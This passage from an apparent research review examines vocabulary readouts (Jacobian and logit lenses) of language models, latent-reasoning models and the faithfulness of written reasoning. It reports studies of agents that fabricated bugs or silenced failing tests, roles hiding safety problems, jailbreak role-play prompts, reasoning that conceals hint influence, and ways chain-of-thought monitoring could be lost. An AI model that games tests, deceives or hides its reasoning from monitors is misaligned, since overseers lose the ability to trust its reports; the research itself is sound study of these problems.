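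Averaging hides how a component's effect varies between contexts. Ostrow and colleagues point this out for whole Jacobians, and it applies to single words too. Suppose a component raises the score of "secret" by 2 in half of all contexts and by 0 in the rest. The averaged map gives it 1 everywhere. The component actually multiplies the odds of "secret" relative to another word by about 7.4 in half of the contexts and leaves them unchanged in the others, while the averaged score corresponds to a factor of 2.7 in all of them. A component that raises "secret" by 1 in every context would get the same score, as would one that raises it by 3 in half of them and lowers it by 1 in the other half. Someone who sees "secret" in the readout for a transcript can't tell from it which of these components is present, or which half of the contexts the transcript belongs to.

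The disposition may still be present in contexts where it has no effect. A glass wrapped in packing material is still fragile even though it won't break if it falls, and philosophers say that the packing masks its fragility. It is reasonable to describe the disposition to say "secret" in the same way, but a masked disposition doesn't explain what the model did in that transcript, just as the wrapped glass's fragility doesn't explain what happens when it falls. We can also point to the packing that protects the glass, whereas a model may contain nothing that blocks the effect. The later layers may not use the component in that kind of text, in which case "masked disposition" overstates what is only an average taken mostly over other texts.

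### Predictions, actions, beliefs and steps of reasoning

A prediction of the next token concerns one position in one text. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". After the token "ook" in "crookedly", the only sensible continuation is "edly". The lens gave that continuation in the final layers, but it ranked "orange" first over a range of earlier layers. "Orange" would be plainly wrong as a prediction of the next token, but that doesn't show that the model lacked a disposition to say it. Testing for the disposition requires other contexts, such as one in which somebody asks the model what it was thinking of.

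Dispositions to act are harder to separate from verbal ones, because everything a language model does, including its use of tools, consists of tokens. They still differ, since a refusal to commit blackmail may also contain the word "blackmail". In another experiment, the same researchers recorded which of two outcomes Sonnet 4.5 preferred, for example better animal welfare or cheaper food, and then wrote the start of its reply using the option it had rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout straight afterwards, yet the model went on to argue for the rejected option in 88 percent of cases and never returned to its own. When the researchers instead started the reply with a factual error or an obviously wrong choice for somebody else, "BUT" was much weaker, but the model nearly always corrected itself or ended its turn. Using "BUT" to predict whether the model would object would therefore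 have been less accurate than chance in this experiment. Other words of conflict, such as "false" and "although", were common in all these conditions.

A direction can also have a large effect on a model's behaviour that the words matched to it don't suggest. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, use the Jacobian lens to find out what a direction disposes Qwen3-32B to say. The direction separates the model's ordinary assistant state from states in which it plays a character, and they computed it separately in 31 languages. In 26 of them, the Jacobian-lens vector that best matched it was the one for "recommendations" or "policies". They also tested the model on harmful requests wrapped in a role-play prompt designed to get round its safety training. Pushing it strongly along such a direction, towards the assistant state, cut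 the rate of harmful help from 51.1 to 22.9 percent.

Even on philosophical accounts that treat belief as a set of dispositions, believing something involves more than being ready to say it. In Gilbert Ryle's example in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), someone who believes that the ice is thin is prone to say so, but also to skate warily and to warn other skaters. A disposition to say the single word "thin" is much less than this, because it doesn't specify what is thin, and the word also occurs in "the ice isn't thin".

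An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues separates a model's disposition to say a word from how the rest of its state represents the input. They showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. "Python" rose sharply in the Jacobian lens. They also built a separate measure of the programming language from the model's states on real code, leaving out the J-space component. This measure hardly moved under the instruction, though it did move when the model was shown real Python code. The results were similar when they asked the model to imagine a present-tense sentence in the past tense, or a noun as a verb. So the instruction made the model more disposed to say "Python" without changing how the rest of its state represented the code. This is a good reason not to read "Python" in the lens as "the model thinks this is Python", though it doesn't establish which part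 of the state, if either, deserves to be called a belief.

A component that makes a model more likely to say a word on average may do the opposite in the particular context where a step of reasoning takes place. Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that imply a concept without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They then asked the model either to name the country or to name a country that the sentence does *not* describe, and kept the 63 items that it answered correctly under both instructions. When they removed the concept's direction from the earliest part of the middle layers, the model could still name the concept, but it failed to avoid it about five times as often. In those layers, the "France" component apparently helped keep the model from saying "France". Removing the direction from later layers made the word less likely under both instructions,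 as the definition implies.

### An injected "lightning"

If J-lens vectors are dispositions, adding a word's vector to a state should make the model say that word only when an occasion arises. Gurnee and colleagues checked this in their injected-thought experiment, which tests whether a model notices a planted concept. They first started the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, without injecting anything. The model's most likely next word was "elephant", which was already high in the readout at a comma in the question.

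Adding the J-lens vector for "lightning" to the state at every token of the user's message led the model to say "lightning" where its reply was supposed to name the thought, but not earlier in the reply. Across 100 concepts, the model named the injected one in most trials. Adding the part of a concept's representation that lies outside the J-space produced few reports, even at several times the strength.

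To test how the effect travels from the question to the answer, the researchers switched off the one percent of attention heads (the units that copy information between positions) that relay J-lens vectors most faithfully. The rate of correct reports fell from 54 to 9 percent. Switching off the same number of random heads did not lower the rate.

These results are good evidence for a verbal disposition, but much weaker evidence that the model notices what is in its own state. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) ran a related test in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, using 821 concepts and two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Their question let the model deny that anything had happened. Depending on the layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in up to 53.9 percent of coherent trials, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9 percent. It named the wrong concept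 4,733 times, and 74.8 percent of those answers were "apple". Neither model claimed to detect an injection in the control runs without one.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened without detecting what it is. When a model names the right concept, they attribute this to the injection itself, which makes the model tend to talk about the injected concept. In their main experiment, the injection continued while the model wrote its answer. When they stopped it at the end of the question, the models named the right concept far less often.

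Gurnee and colleagues injected only during the user's message, so continued injection during the reply can't explain the model's reports. But a J-lens vector is by construction a direction that makes its word more likely at later positions, so "lightning" is expected in the reply whether or not the model noticed the injection. The word's absence from the rest of the reply is more informative, but it may not require noticing either. Most positions in a reply have a strongly preferred next word, which a moderate push can't displace. Many words are plausible where the model names the thought, so the same push can make "lightning" more likely than alternatives such as "elephant".

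### Told to think of it, told not to, or merely reading it

In the copying experiment, the researchers varied what they told the model about the concept in the prompt. They counted a trial as positive if the concept ranked first in the readout at any copied token and any middle layer. Prompts that didn't mention the concept almost never met this criterion, even though a single token and layer were enough.

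| What the prompt does | How often the concept appears |
|---|---|
| Tells the model to concentrate on it | most often |
| Only mentions it | almost as often |
| Tells the model not to think about it | about as often as a mention |
| Calls it irrelevant to the task | well below a mention, but above zero |

The pattern held for items in a category, such as citrus fruits, and for sums done silently. In a third task, counting the characters in a line, the results depended heavily on how the instruction to count was worded. With Claude Opus 4.5, between 14 and 56 percent of the numbers that ranked first were correct, depending on the instruction.

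Gurnee and colleagues take the drop in the last row as evidence that the model can partly control what is in its J-space. That seems right, but the small difference between the first two rows matters more for anyone reading a transcript. If the prompt contains the word "fraud", the word may appear in the readout because the model is thinking about fraud or simply because it has read the word. A definition in terms of dispositions predicts this, since a word that has just appeared in a text is more likely to appear again.

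Words in a readout that don't appear in the prompt can also be hard to interpret. When a model was told not to think of a concept and the instruction failed, "damn" was among the top five words in 82 percent of trials with the finished model, compared with 30 percent for the version before it was trained as an assistant. The researchers tentatively suggest that the model is registering its own failure, but they concede that the instruction alone might produce the word. Stories about people trying not to think of something tend to contain mild swearing, so a disposition to say "damn" would fit the context even if the model hadn't registered a failure.

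Whether the model has to name a concept makes a clearer difference to the readout. In one experiment, the model read the same passage, set in the past, for two tasks. It had to predict the next word in one and state when the events took place in the other. "Past" appeared in the readout only when the model had to state the time, although it also needed the tense to predict the next word and got the tense right. The readout did not show the tense when the model was using it without having to name it.

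### Words the model has not read yet

Word lists give another way to check whether a readout shows which words a model's internal state represents. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words and applied the lens at each comma. They counted a word as present if it was among the lens's top 25 at any middle layer.

When the list was made up of unrelated words, the readout at any comma contained about six of the words the model had already read, and only one or two at any single layer. When the words came from one family, such as animals, the readout contained nearly all 80 after the first few items, including words the model had not yet reached. After the single word "shark", it contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When a list switched from animals to colours, a single colour displaced most of the animals.

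The model can't be recalling words it hasn't read, and its capacity presumably doesn't jump from six items to eighty. The researchers think it represents the category as a whole, and that the lens shows this as many individual members. This fits the disposition reading, since the name of any animal becomes more likely after a few animals. At a comma in a list of animals, some of this increase is ordinary next-word prediction.

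Related words can also have similar J-lens vectors, so one component of a state can put several of them in the readout. For example, if the vectors for "shark" and "whale" both have length one and their dot product is 0.7, a state that consists only of the "shark" vector gives "whale" 70 percent of the score of "shark". An auditor who sees "fake", "fraud" and "forged" in the same readout may therefore have one piece of evidence rather than three.

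### Counterfactual reflection training

Gurnee and colleagues use a training experiment to argue that the words in a readout bear on what a model does, and not only on what it is ready to say. They predict that if a model reasons with the same representations it uses for speaking, then changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there, even if nobody asks it to say anything.

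They call the method counterfactual reflection training, and tried it on Claude Haiku 4.5:

1. They took 10,000 tasks from Anthropic's training environments, let the model start on them, and cut each attempt off at a random turn. In some attempts the model had already done something undesirable.
2. They added an interruption, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. They gave the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution (its written guidelines for Claude) and had it write a reflection of a few paragraphs on the task in hand.
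4. They deleted the principles and trained the model to produce the reflection from the task and the question alone. The training signal came only from the words of the reflection.

The tests did not interrupt the model, and it wrote no reflections. The first test used 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted a bug itself. The model had to continue each transcript and write a progress report. The second test gave the model 100 professional roles, each with a hidden instruction to deceive, such as by playing down safety problems, and a user asked it an innocent question. Another language model graded five answers per case from 0 (full disclosure) to 1 (outright deception).

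After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" were more prominent in the readouts taken before the model answered. The researchers removed the directions for such words from both the original and the trained model, 176 in the first test and 63 in the second.

| Test | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated bug | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Fabricated bug, directions removed | 0.25 | 0.22 |
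| Deceptive role | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Deceptive role, directions removed | 0.48 | 0.23 |

The first test is strong evidence against the objection that such a state is "merely a disposition". Training on what the model would say made its reports more honest, and removing the directions for those words took away most of the improvement. If the words had been a by-product of the training, removing their directions should have left the improvement intact. Removing the same directions from the original model didn't change its score, so the removal doesn't just make any model less honest.

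In the second test, removing the directions raised the trained model's score by 0.18, more than half of the 0.33 improvement from training. But it also raised the original model's score by 0.10, so part of the trained model's loss is unrelated to what the training added. A fairer measure is the gap between the two models, which shrank from 0.33 to 0.25. By that measure, the directions account for about a quarter of the training's effect, compared with five-sixths in the first test. This calculation assumes that the directions have the same effect in both models, which may be false. The rise in the original model's score also suggests that its readiness to speak about ethics influenced its conduct before the training.

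Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the rest of the improvement in the second test comes from words missing from their list or from changes the lens can't detect. The training may also have formed a habit of disclosure that doesn't work through words. The reflections discuss concrete misconduct, and one describes the model's trick for silencing a failed software test as deceptive. Learning to write such a text could change behaviour in several ways at once. Training on equally long reflections about an unrelated subject, or removing the same number of unrelated directions, would help separate these effects.

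The experiment supports a causal link between verbal dispositions and conduct, at least for honesty in this model. The link is between averages, over 135 reports in the first test and 500 answers in the second. These averages don't show whether the reports with "honest" highest in the readout were the most honest, which an auditor with a single transcript would need to know.

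## Whether a series of readouts amounts to a line of reasoning

While Claude Opus 4.5 works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the top readouts at successive depths are "21", "42" and "49". These match the steps of the calculation, but they form a line of reasoning only if the model used each number to calculate the next. It may instead have calculated the three numbers separately, with each becoming readable at a different depth.

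### Three conditions

A series of readable words amounts to a line of reasoning if it meets three conditions:

1. The steps come in the order the inference needs.
2. Each step depends on the one before. If a step had been different, the next one would have been different to match.
3. The answer depends on the last step in the same way.

Suppose someone changes 21 to 22 inside the model and leaves the prompt alone. If the model reasons step by step, 42 should become 44 and the answer should become 51. Changing only 42 to 44 should also give 51.

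Intermediate results can easily appear in the right order even if none of them was calculated from the one before. The expression (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 also equals 8 + 34 + 7, because 4 × 2 is 8 and 17 × 2 is 34. A model that calculates it this way doesn't use 21, but may represent it anyway because "4 + 17" is in the prompt. It takes one operation to get 21, two to get 42 and three to get 49, so the numbers would probably become readable in that order even if the model calculated all three in parallel.

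The readouts can also appear out of order when the reasoning is sound. If the model uses 21 to calculate 42, it must have calculated 21 in an earlier layer. A lens may still show 42 before 21 because it picks up 42 more easily.

### The arithmetic example

Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it answers correctly, and tracked the ranks of the intermediate results, 21 and 42, and the answer, 49, in the Jacobian lens at the last token. All three numbers are missing from the readout in roughly the first third of the layers and then rise together. They separate at around 71% of the model's depth, where 21 reaches first place. 42 follows about eight percentage points later, and 49 reaches first place only in the final layers.

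The readouts therefore meet the condition on order, though less clearly than the list of top words suggests. The number 49 was already rising before 21 reached the top rank, so the model may have computed a rough answer before it finished the first step.

Gurnee and colleagues report that activation patching confirms the order. This method copies an internal state from a run on a different prompt into the run under study and checks whether the output changes. They found that the depths at which the lens shows the numbers are also the depths that matter causally for the calculation. This is evidence that the answer depends on the states at those depths. It is weaker evidence that 42 depends on 21, because a copied state normally contains other information besides the number. A direct test would replace only the 21 with 22 and check whether later readouts show 44.

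Their questions with one hidden step, such as the one about webs, provide more evidence about the order of the steps. In a swap, the researchers exchanged the strengths of two words' directions in the state. Swapping the hidden step took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer, so the model also uses the steps in the order in which they become readable. But a question with only one hidden step can't show that one hidden step depends on another.

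Numbers are also a difficult case for the Jacobian lens. When the researchers swapped one number word for another in short prompts about numbers, the answer did not change to match in any of 48 trials at normal strength. The same kind of swap worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries. The researchers suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or that its working representation of a number may not line up with the lens's direction for that number. In either case, "21" in the readout could be a by-product of the calculation.

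Another experiment is more encouraging because the model's answer did depend on the number in the readout. The model had to count the characters in a line of text and give the first letter of the count. When the researchers moved all counts in the forties to the sixties, its answer changed from "F" to "S".

For the arithmetic prompt, the readouts show the intermediate results in the right order, and patching gives evidence that the answer depends on them. It is plausible that 42 depends on 21, but this has not been tested directly.

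### Models that reason in vectors

Latent-reasoning models work through intermediate steps as vectors instead of text. They write nothing between the question and the answer, so vocabulary readouts are an obvious way to follow those steps.

Two of them, Coconut and CODI, change what the model reads back in. Instead of a chosen token, the next input is the last layer's vector itself:

$$x_{t+1} = h_{\text{final},\,t}$$

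CODI first passes the vector through a small trained network. After a fixed number of these latent steps, a marker ends the reasoning and the model writes its answer. Both models learn from written solutions. Coconut's training replaces the written steps with vectors in stages. CODI learns to reason in text and in vectors at the same time, and its training aligns the two modes' internal states at one key token.

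Huginn and Ouro instead run the same layers several times before each output token. Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters, with two opening blocks, four repeated blocks, and two closing blocks. With 16 repetitions, a vector passes through 68 blocks. Ouro, from ByteDance and several universities, normally runs its entire stack of layers four times.

In all four models, each latent step takes the previous step's vector as input. The few words at the top of a readout reflect part of that vector, and the next step may use a different part, so successive readouts don't necessarily form a chain of thought.

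### Answers that don't need the latent steps

The easiest test is to cut the latent steps short and see whether the answer changes. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, did this with versions of Coconut and CODI built on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B. The models had six latent steps, and they inserted the end marker after zero to five of them. They used one dataset of school arithmetic and two of logic puzzles about whether something belongs to a category, given a set of "is a" statements.

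On the logic puzzles, the models usually gave the same answer with no latent steps as with all six. Models that reasoned in text needed 47 to 98 percent of their written steps before their answers stopped changing.

The latent-reasoning models had nevertheless beaten the others on one of the two puzzle sets. To find out why, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could each answer directly, after written steps, or after latent steps. Coconut did equally well on the puzzles with and without latent steps, and CODI's scores differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. The earlier advantage apparently came from training on worked solutions.

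Earlier researchers projected Coconut's latent steps onto the vocabulary, found that the steps represented several possible paths through a puzzle at once, and suggested that the model searches these paths in parallel. If the answer is the same without the latent steps, it doesn't depend on the search that the readouts seem to show. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that the model might still search while it reads the prompt.

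On the arithmetic problems, all the models needed at least some of their steps. The researchers therefore interpreted the readouts only for those problems.

### An order that changes with the lens

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the right order in Huginn's readouts and mostly didn't find it. They gave the model 2,000 problems with three one-digit numbers, such as (9 + 8) × 2, and told it to give only the final answer. It got 19 percent right. They read its states with the logit lens and with a "coda lens", which first passes the state through Huginn's two closing blocks.

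The two lenses gave very different words for the same states:

| State after | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| First repeated block | "5", "3", "1" | "answer", "answers", "clarification" |
| Fourth repeated block | "inc", "unity", "friendships" | "6", "5", "1" |

With the coda lens, nearly all of the top words from the fourth block of every repetition are numbers. Someone who had only the logit lens would conclude that the model stops processing numbers in that block and starts again in the next one.

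To look for steps, Lu and colleagues selected 67 problems that the model answered correctly and that had different single-digit intermediate and final results. In 2 × 3 + 1, for example, step-by-step reasoning should make 6 prominent before 7. Instead, both results rose quickly in the first few repetitions, and the final one generally ranked above the intermediate one. In most examples their order reversed around the sixth repetition. The researchers suggest that the model might be re-evaluating its answer there, but they did not investigate further.

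More repetitions didn't help much either. On GSM8K, Huginn's accuracy without written steps rose from 3.1 percent with four repetitions to 4.9 percent with 32, and didn't improve beyond that. With written steps, it reached 24.9 percent under strict marking and 38.1 percent under lenient marking.

These results count against an orderly chain of thought in Huginn, but not decisively. For each lens, the researchers read the block whose output best matched the model's final prediction. That choice may favour the answer over the intermediate step, as the tuned lens does. The model also got most of these problems wrong, and some of the 67 correct answers may have been lucky guesses made without intermediate steps. Lu and colleagues say that latent reasoning could exist in a form their lenses miss, and they recommend activation patching.

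A small student project by von Busch (2026) also found that the results depend on the lens, and reported that Huginn's decoded answers change from wrong to right over the repetitions. Either a step-by-step calculation or a guess that improves with each pass would produce that pattern.

Forum experiments on CODI found a similar disagreement between lenses. In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 new members, and then each member recruits 2 more people. The steps are 8, 16 and 24, with 24 the correct answer. With the logit lens, 8 and 16 appeared at separate latent steps, but the final answer never did. With a tuned lens, "10" also appeared, and the experimenter counted it as the final answer, although it is the sum of the three numbers in the prompt. The tuned lens may have detected a wrong answer in the model's internal state, or it may have introduced the number itself.

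A follow-up post, *Latent Reasoning Sprint #2*, counted how often the final answer appeared among the lens's top words, using list lengths from one to ten. The count peaked at latent steps 2 and 4 with every version of the tuned lens used. By another measure in the same post, the answer was strongest at steps 3 and 5. The choice of measure could therefore determine whether the answer seems to come after the intermediate results.

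### Finding a known solution in the readouts

Dilgren and Wiegreffe got much better results when they tested for order. They took the top ten words at each latent step and searched backwards from the answer for a complete reference solution. They required the numbers used in a calculation to appear before its result.

One problem asks how long someone spends on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. In a version of Coconut, the readouts followed the order of a worked solution. They showed 3 and 10, then 30, then 5 and 8, then 40, and finally 70.

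For Coconut on GPT-2 Small, the search found the original reference solution in 54 percent of correctly answered problems. Allowing other valid solutions raised this to 65 percent, and it rose to 93 percent when the numbers in a calculation could also come straight from the question. The other three models reached 65 to 71 percent when numbers could come from the question but only 8 to 17 percent when they could not, because their readouts generally contained the results of calculations but not the numbers that went into them.

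A loose enough search through ten words per step could find almost anything, so the researchers also searched for solutions to unrelated problems with the same number of steps. Even with five such solutions to choose from, they found one in only 2 to 8 percent of cases. So the readouts do contain the steps of the right solution, usually in a workable order.

The search still can't establish that the model follows that solution. It also found a reference solution in 24 to 36 percent of the problems that the models got wrong, where a wrong solution was more strongly represented. The readouts rarely contained signs such as "+" or "×", so the search left them out. A readout may show 30 and 40 without the operation that connects them, and the reader knows only from the reference solution that they should be added.

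### Changing the prompt and changing the step

Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method needs no reference solution. It takes the top-ranked whole number at each latent step and lists the calculations that could have produced it from earlier results or numbers in the question. It then tests each candidate by changing one of the numbers in the prompt. If 30 comes from 3 × 10, changing 3 crosswords to 4 should change the 30 to 40. The researchers tried three such changes per step, on 460 problems in which every number was different and took up a single token.

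For Coconut on GPT-2 Small, 93 percent of correctly answered problems had a complete verified solution when at least one of the three changes had to work for each step. The rate fell to 84 percent when two had to work and 67 percent when all three did. Rates for Coconut on Llama-3.2-1B were up to 49 percentage points lower. Verified solutions were much rarer for wrong answers, by up to 62 points for Coconut on GPT-2 Small, which suggests that the model makes more mistakes when it skips steps.

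This is better evidence than order alone, since a number that only happened to be in the readout would not keep changing correctly. But changing the prompt doesn't show whether the model uses that number to reach its answer. With 4 crosswords, the total goes from 70 to 80. A model that adds 30 and 40 would show this change, and so would a model that works out the total directly from the prompt and represents 30 without using it. Telling them apart requires changing the model's representation of 30 while keeping the prompt the same.

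Researchers tried this on CODI in another forum experiment. In problems like the one about the team, the third latent vector holds the first intermediate result and the fifth holds the second. Replacing either vector with an average from other problems with the same intermediate result didn't affect accuracy, but using an average from problems with different results lowered it. Replacing the fifth vector with one for a different number made the model give the answer that fits the new number far more often than a random vector did, though still not very often. The answer therefore depends partly on the last intermediate step and partly on what the model works out from the prompt.

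The experiment doesn't settle whether the second intermediate result depends on the first. Replacing the third vector lowers accuracy, but the last calculation, 8 + 16, uses the 8 again, so accuracy would drop even if the model had worked out 16 without using the 8. A better test would replace 8 with 9 in the third vector and check whether the fifth vector changes from 16 to 18.

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) used tasks that make such shortcuts harder, because each result has to go into the next calculation. It combined the logit lens with patching and other methods. With two or three calculations in a row, all the intermediate results could be decoded at CODI's latent steps. The last input, which would be the 7 in (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, took a separate, nearly direct route to the answer and joined the rest late. A line of reasoning can therefore be real even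 if it leaves out an input that the answer needs.

All this evidence comes from small models that learned to reason from written solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their encouraging results may result from that training, and that projecting onto the vocabulary might not work on models that learn latent reasoning without written solutions.

### Does training each loop make its readout faithful?

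Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, are considerably more optimistic about readouts. Their model, Ouro, can stop after any of its loops, and its training rewards good predictions at each of them. If $\ell^{(t)}$ is the error in predicting the next token after loop $t$, and $p(t)$ is the probability that the model stops there, the training minimises

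$$\sum_t p(t)\,\ell^{(t)} - \beta H(p)$$

The second term rewards the model for spreading its stopping points over several loops. Zhu and colleagues argue that projecting the state after each loop onto the vocabulary gives "a faithful snapshot of what the model currently represents", because the training acts directly on that state.

The objection that the logit lens assumes shared coordinates does not apply to readouts taken after each of Ouro's loops, because Ouro may have to turn the state after any loop into a token. Each readout shows what Ouro would output if it stopped there.

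However, the same training makes the readout less likely to show intermediate steps. When the question is the colour of Mars, the training rewards every loop for predicting "red" and none for predicting "Mars". The better the training works, the more the readouts become successive attempts at the answer, which can all be accurate without any of them being a reason for the next.

Zhu and colleagues also set a stricter requirement. They call a thinking process faithful only if it is procedurally correct and causally coupled to the answer, meaning that changing an intermediate state should change the answer accordingly. They say they can't manipulate the latent process, and instead observe whether the model's answers change from loop to loop.

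The researchers had the model judge whether the two questions in each of 1,000 pairs from Quora mean the same thing. Its answers after the second and third loops agreed for 55.1 percent of pairs, and its answers after the second and fourth agreed for 36.1 percent. Simple classifiers that read the state at the end of one loop couldn't reliably predict the next loop's answer. The researchers conclude that the model is updating its decision rather than justifying one it had already made.

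The later loops clearly have some effect. But with two possible answers, agreement of 36.1 percent is below the 50 percent expected from coin tosses, and a general shift towards "yes" or "no" could explain it. For example, if one loop gives "yes" for 90 percent of pairs and another for 30 percent, both regardless of the questions, they agree on 34 percent of pairs. A change in the answer doesn't show that the earlier answer contributed to the later one.

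By their own requirement, Zhu and colleagues haven't shown that the readouts are faithful. The test they rule out also seems feasible, since Ouro's weights are public and the forum experiment on CODI used a similar one. Someone could copy the state after the second loop from the run for one pair of questions into the run for another, and see whether the final answer changes to match. A stricter version would change only the part of the state that produces the decoded answer, because copying the whole state could affect the result through information missing from the readout.

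## Readouts and the faithfulness of stated reasoning

Most reasoning models, unlike Coconut or Ouro, write their steps in words, so an auditor can compare the written steps with readouts taken while the model wrote them. Researchers use "faithful" for at least three different properties, and they usually test two of them without looking inside the model, so a difference between the text and the readout doesn't by itself show that the text is unfaithful.

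### Dependence, disclosure and correspondence

Suppose a user asks, "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have? I'd guess 8." The model writes, "Spiders spin webs. Spiders have eight legs. The answer is 8."

- Dependence means that the answer depends on the text. If someone changes "eight legs" to "six legs" before the model answers, it should answer 6.
- Disclosure means that the text mentions what influenced the answer. If the model would have answered differently without the user's guess, the text should mention the guess.
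- Correspondence means that the steps in the text match the computation. In this case the model must have got from webs to spiders and from spiders to eight.

A text can have one of these properties and lack the others. A model that adopts the user's guess of 8 might write a justification for 8 and then take its answer from that justification. The answer depends on the text, but the text does not disclose the guess's influence. Another model might write "You guessed 8, and I agree" after it has already settled on 8. That sentence discloses the influence, but deleting it would not change the answer. A third model may work out (4 + 17) × 2 as 8 + 34 but write "21 × 2 = 42", which is correct arithmetic but not the calculation it used.

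Monitorability, a separate property, is the degree to which someone who reads the text can detect the behaviour they care about. A text can be a poor account of the computation and still reveal that behaviour, for example if a coding agent writes that it will special-case the tests. Young (2026), reviewing this literature in *Lie to Me*, credits Baker and colleagues with arguing that unfaithful written reasoning can still be informative in this way. Conversely, Meek and colleagues found that models can appear faithful on the usual tests but be hard to monitor because they leave out key factors.

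Monitorability also depends on how developers train their models. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (Šekrst, 2026) summarises four ways Korbak and colleagues think it could disappear. Training that rewards only correct outcomes does nothing to keep a model's reasoning legible. Training the reasoning text directly can teach models to hide things in it. Training only the final answers can have a similar effect, because the same parameters produce the answers and the reasoning. Finally, models that reason in vectors may not write any reasoning to monitor.

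### Testing whether the answer depends on the text

The standard tests of whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested Claude models this way by cutting their reasoning short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing steps. The results varied widely between tasks, and larger, more capable models tended to depend less on their written reasoning.

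In their GSM8K experiment, Gurnee and colleagues removed J-space directions from Claude's internal states. This hurt Claude's performance much less when it wrote out its steps than when it didn't, which suggests that the answer depends on intermediate results in the written steps.

This is plausible, but writing also gives the model many more passes through its layers, and some of that extra computation may bypass the J-space and help regardless of which words the model writes. To separate these explanations, someone could remove the J-space directions, change a written "30" to "40", and check whether the answer changes to match more often than it does in the undamaged model.

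Even a clear result would show only whether the model depends on the text it has written. A model can take "30" from its own text and still have chosen its method because of a hint that the text never mentions.

### Testing whether the text discloses an influence

To test whether a model discloses what influenced its answer, researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the answer changes to match the hint, they check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues planted biases in this way and found that models produced plausible reasoning that never mentioned them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the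 time.

These figures are out of date for current models. Young tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine families, using 498 questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. A hint influenced the answer in 10,276 of them.

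| Measure | Share of influenced cases with an acknowledgment |
|---|---|
| Lowest model (Seed-1.6-Flash) | 39.7% |
| Highest model (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) | 89.9% |
| Hints that appeal to consistency | 35.5% |
| Hints that appeal to the user's opinion | 53.9% |

Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did, so it makes little sense to quote one number for how faithful written reasoning is.

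The rates also depend on the classification method. In a separate analysis, Young classified the same 10,276 cases with three methods, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about the user's opinion, agreement between classifiers fell as low as 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These differences are too small to explain the gap between the best and worst models, but the order of the models in between may change with a different classifier. Each condition also ran only once, so some answer changes attributed to the hint may have happened simply because the prompt's wording changed.

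Young also searched for keywords in the models' reasoning text and in their answers to the user. Acknowledgments of the hint appeared in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts and 28.6 percent of the answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence internally and then suppress it. That goes further than this evidence supports, because the reasoning text is also output and may not reflect the model's internal states, a keyword match may come from a sentence that dismisses the hint, and short answers leave out most things. Still, someone who reads only the answers will miss most of the acknowledgments.

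Readouts add limited evidence to these tests because the hint is in the prompt, so "expert" may well appear in the readout whether or not the remark had any effect. Comparing runs with and without the hint reveals its influence.

### When the readout and the text disagree

Readouts are most directly relevant to correspondence. A concept can appear in both the readout and the text, only in the readout, only in the text, or in neither.

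| | In the text | Not in the text |
|---|---|---|
| In the readout | The model was disposed to use the word and did. Whether the answer depended on it remains open. | There may be an unstated step or influence, which an intervention could test. |
| Not in the readout | The lens may have missed the concept, the page may be holding it, or the step may be decoration. | This is weak evidence that the concept played no part, and only if the lens is known to show it. |

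Auditors will be most interested in a concept that appears in the readout but not in the text. For example, a chemistry question might mention that a professor favours B, and the model might write a chemical argument for B while "professor" stays high in the readout. This suggests concealed deference, but there are other possible explanations. The word may be there because the model has just read it, a kind of priming. It may be an association that plays no part in the answer, as "lemon" might be in a question about acids. Or the model may have considered following the professor and rejected the idea, in which case the chemical argument could be its real reason.

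Each explanation suggests a different test. If priming explains the word "professor", it should still appear in the readout when the prompt says that the professor merely typed the question. If the word is an idle association, removing its direction should not change the answer. A rejected option is harder to test for, because removing it might change the answer even though the model rejected it. A concept can affect the answer by being ruled out, as in the experiment where the "France" component helped a model avoid naming France.

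#### The unspoken "BUT"

The preference experiment by Gurnee and colleagues is probably the most striking published case of a readout that conflicts with the text. "BUT" was strong in the readout, yet Claude argued for the option it had rejected in 88 percent of cases. It ended its turn in 11 percent, and in the one remaining case it backtracked, but only to state that it has no preferences. In the comparison cases, where the given opening contained a factual error or an obviously wrong choice for a third person, Claude argued for the opening 3 percent of the time.

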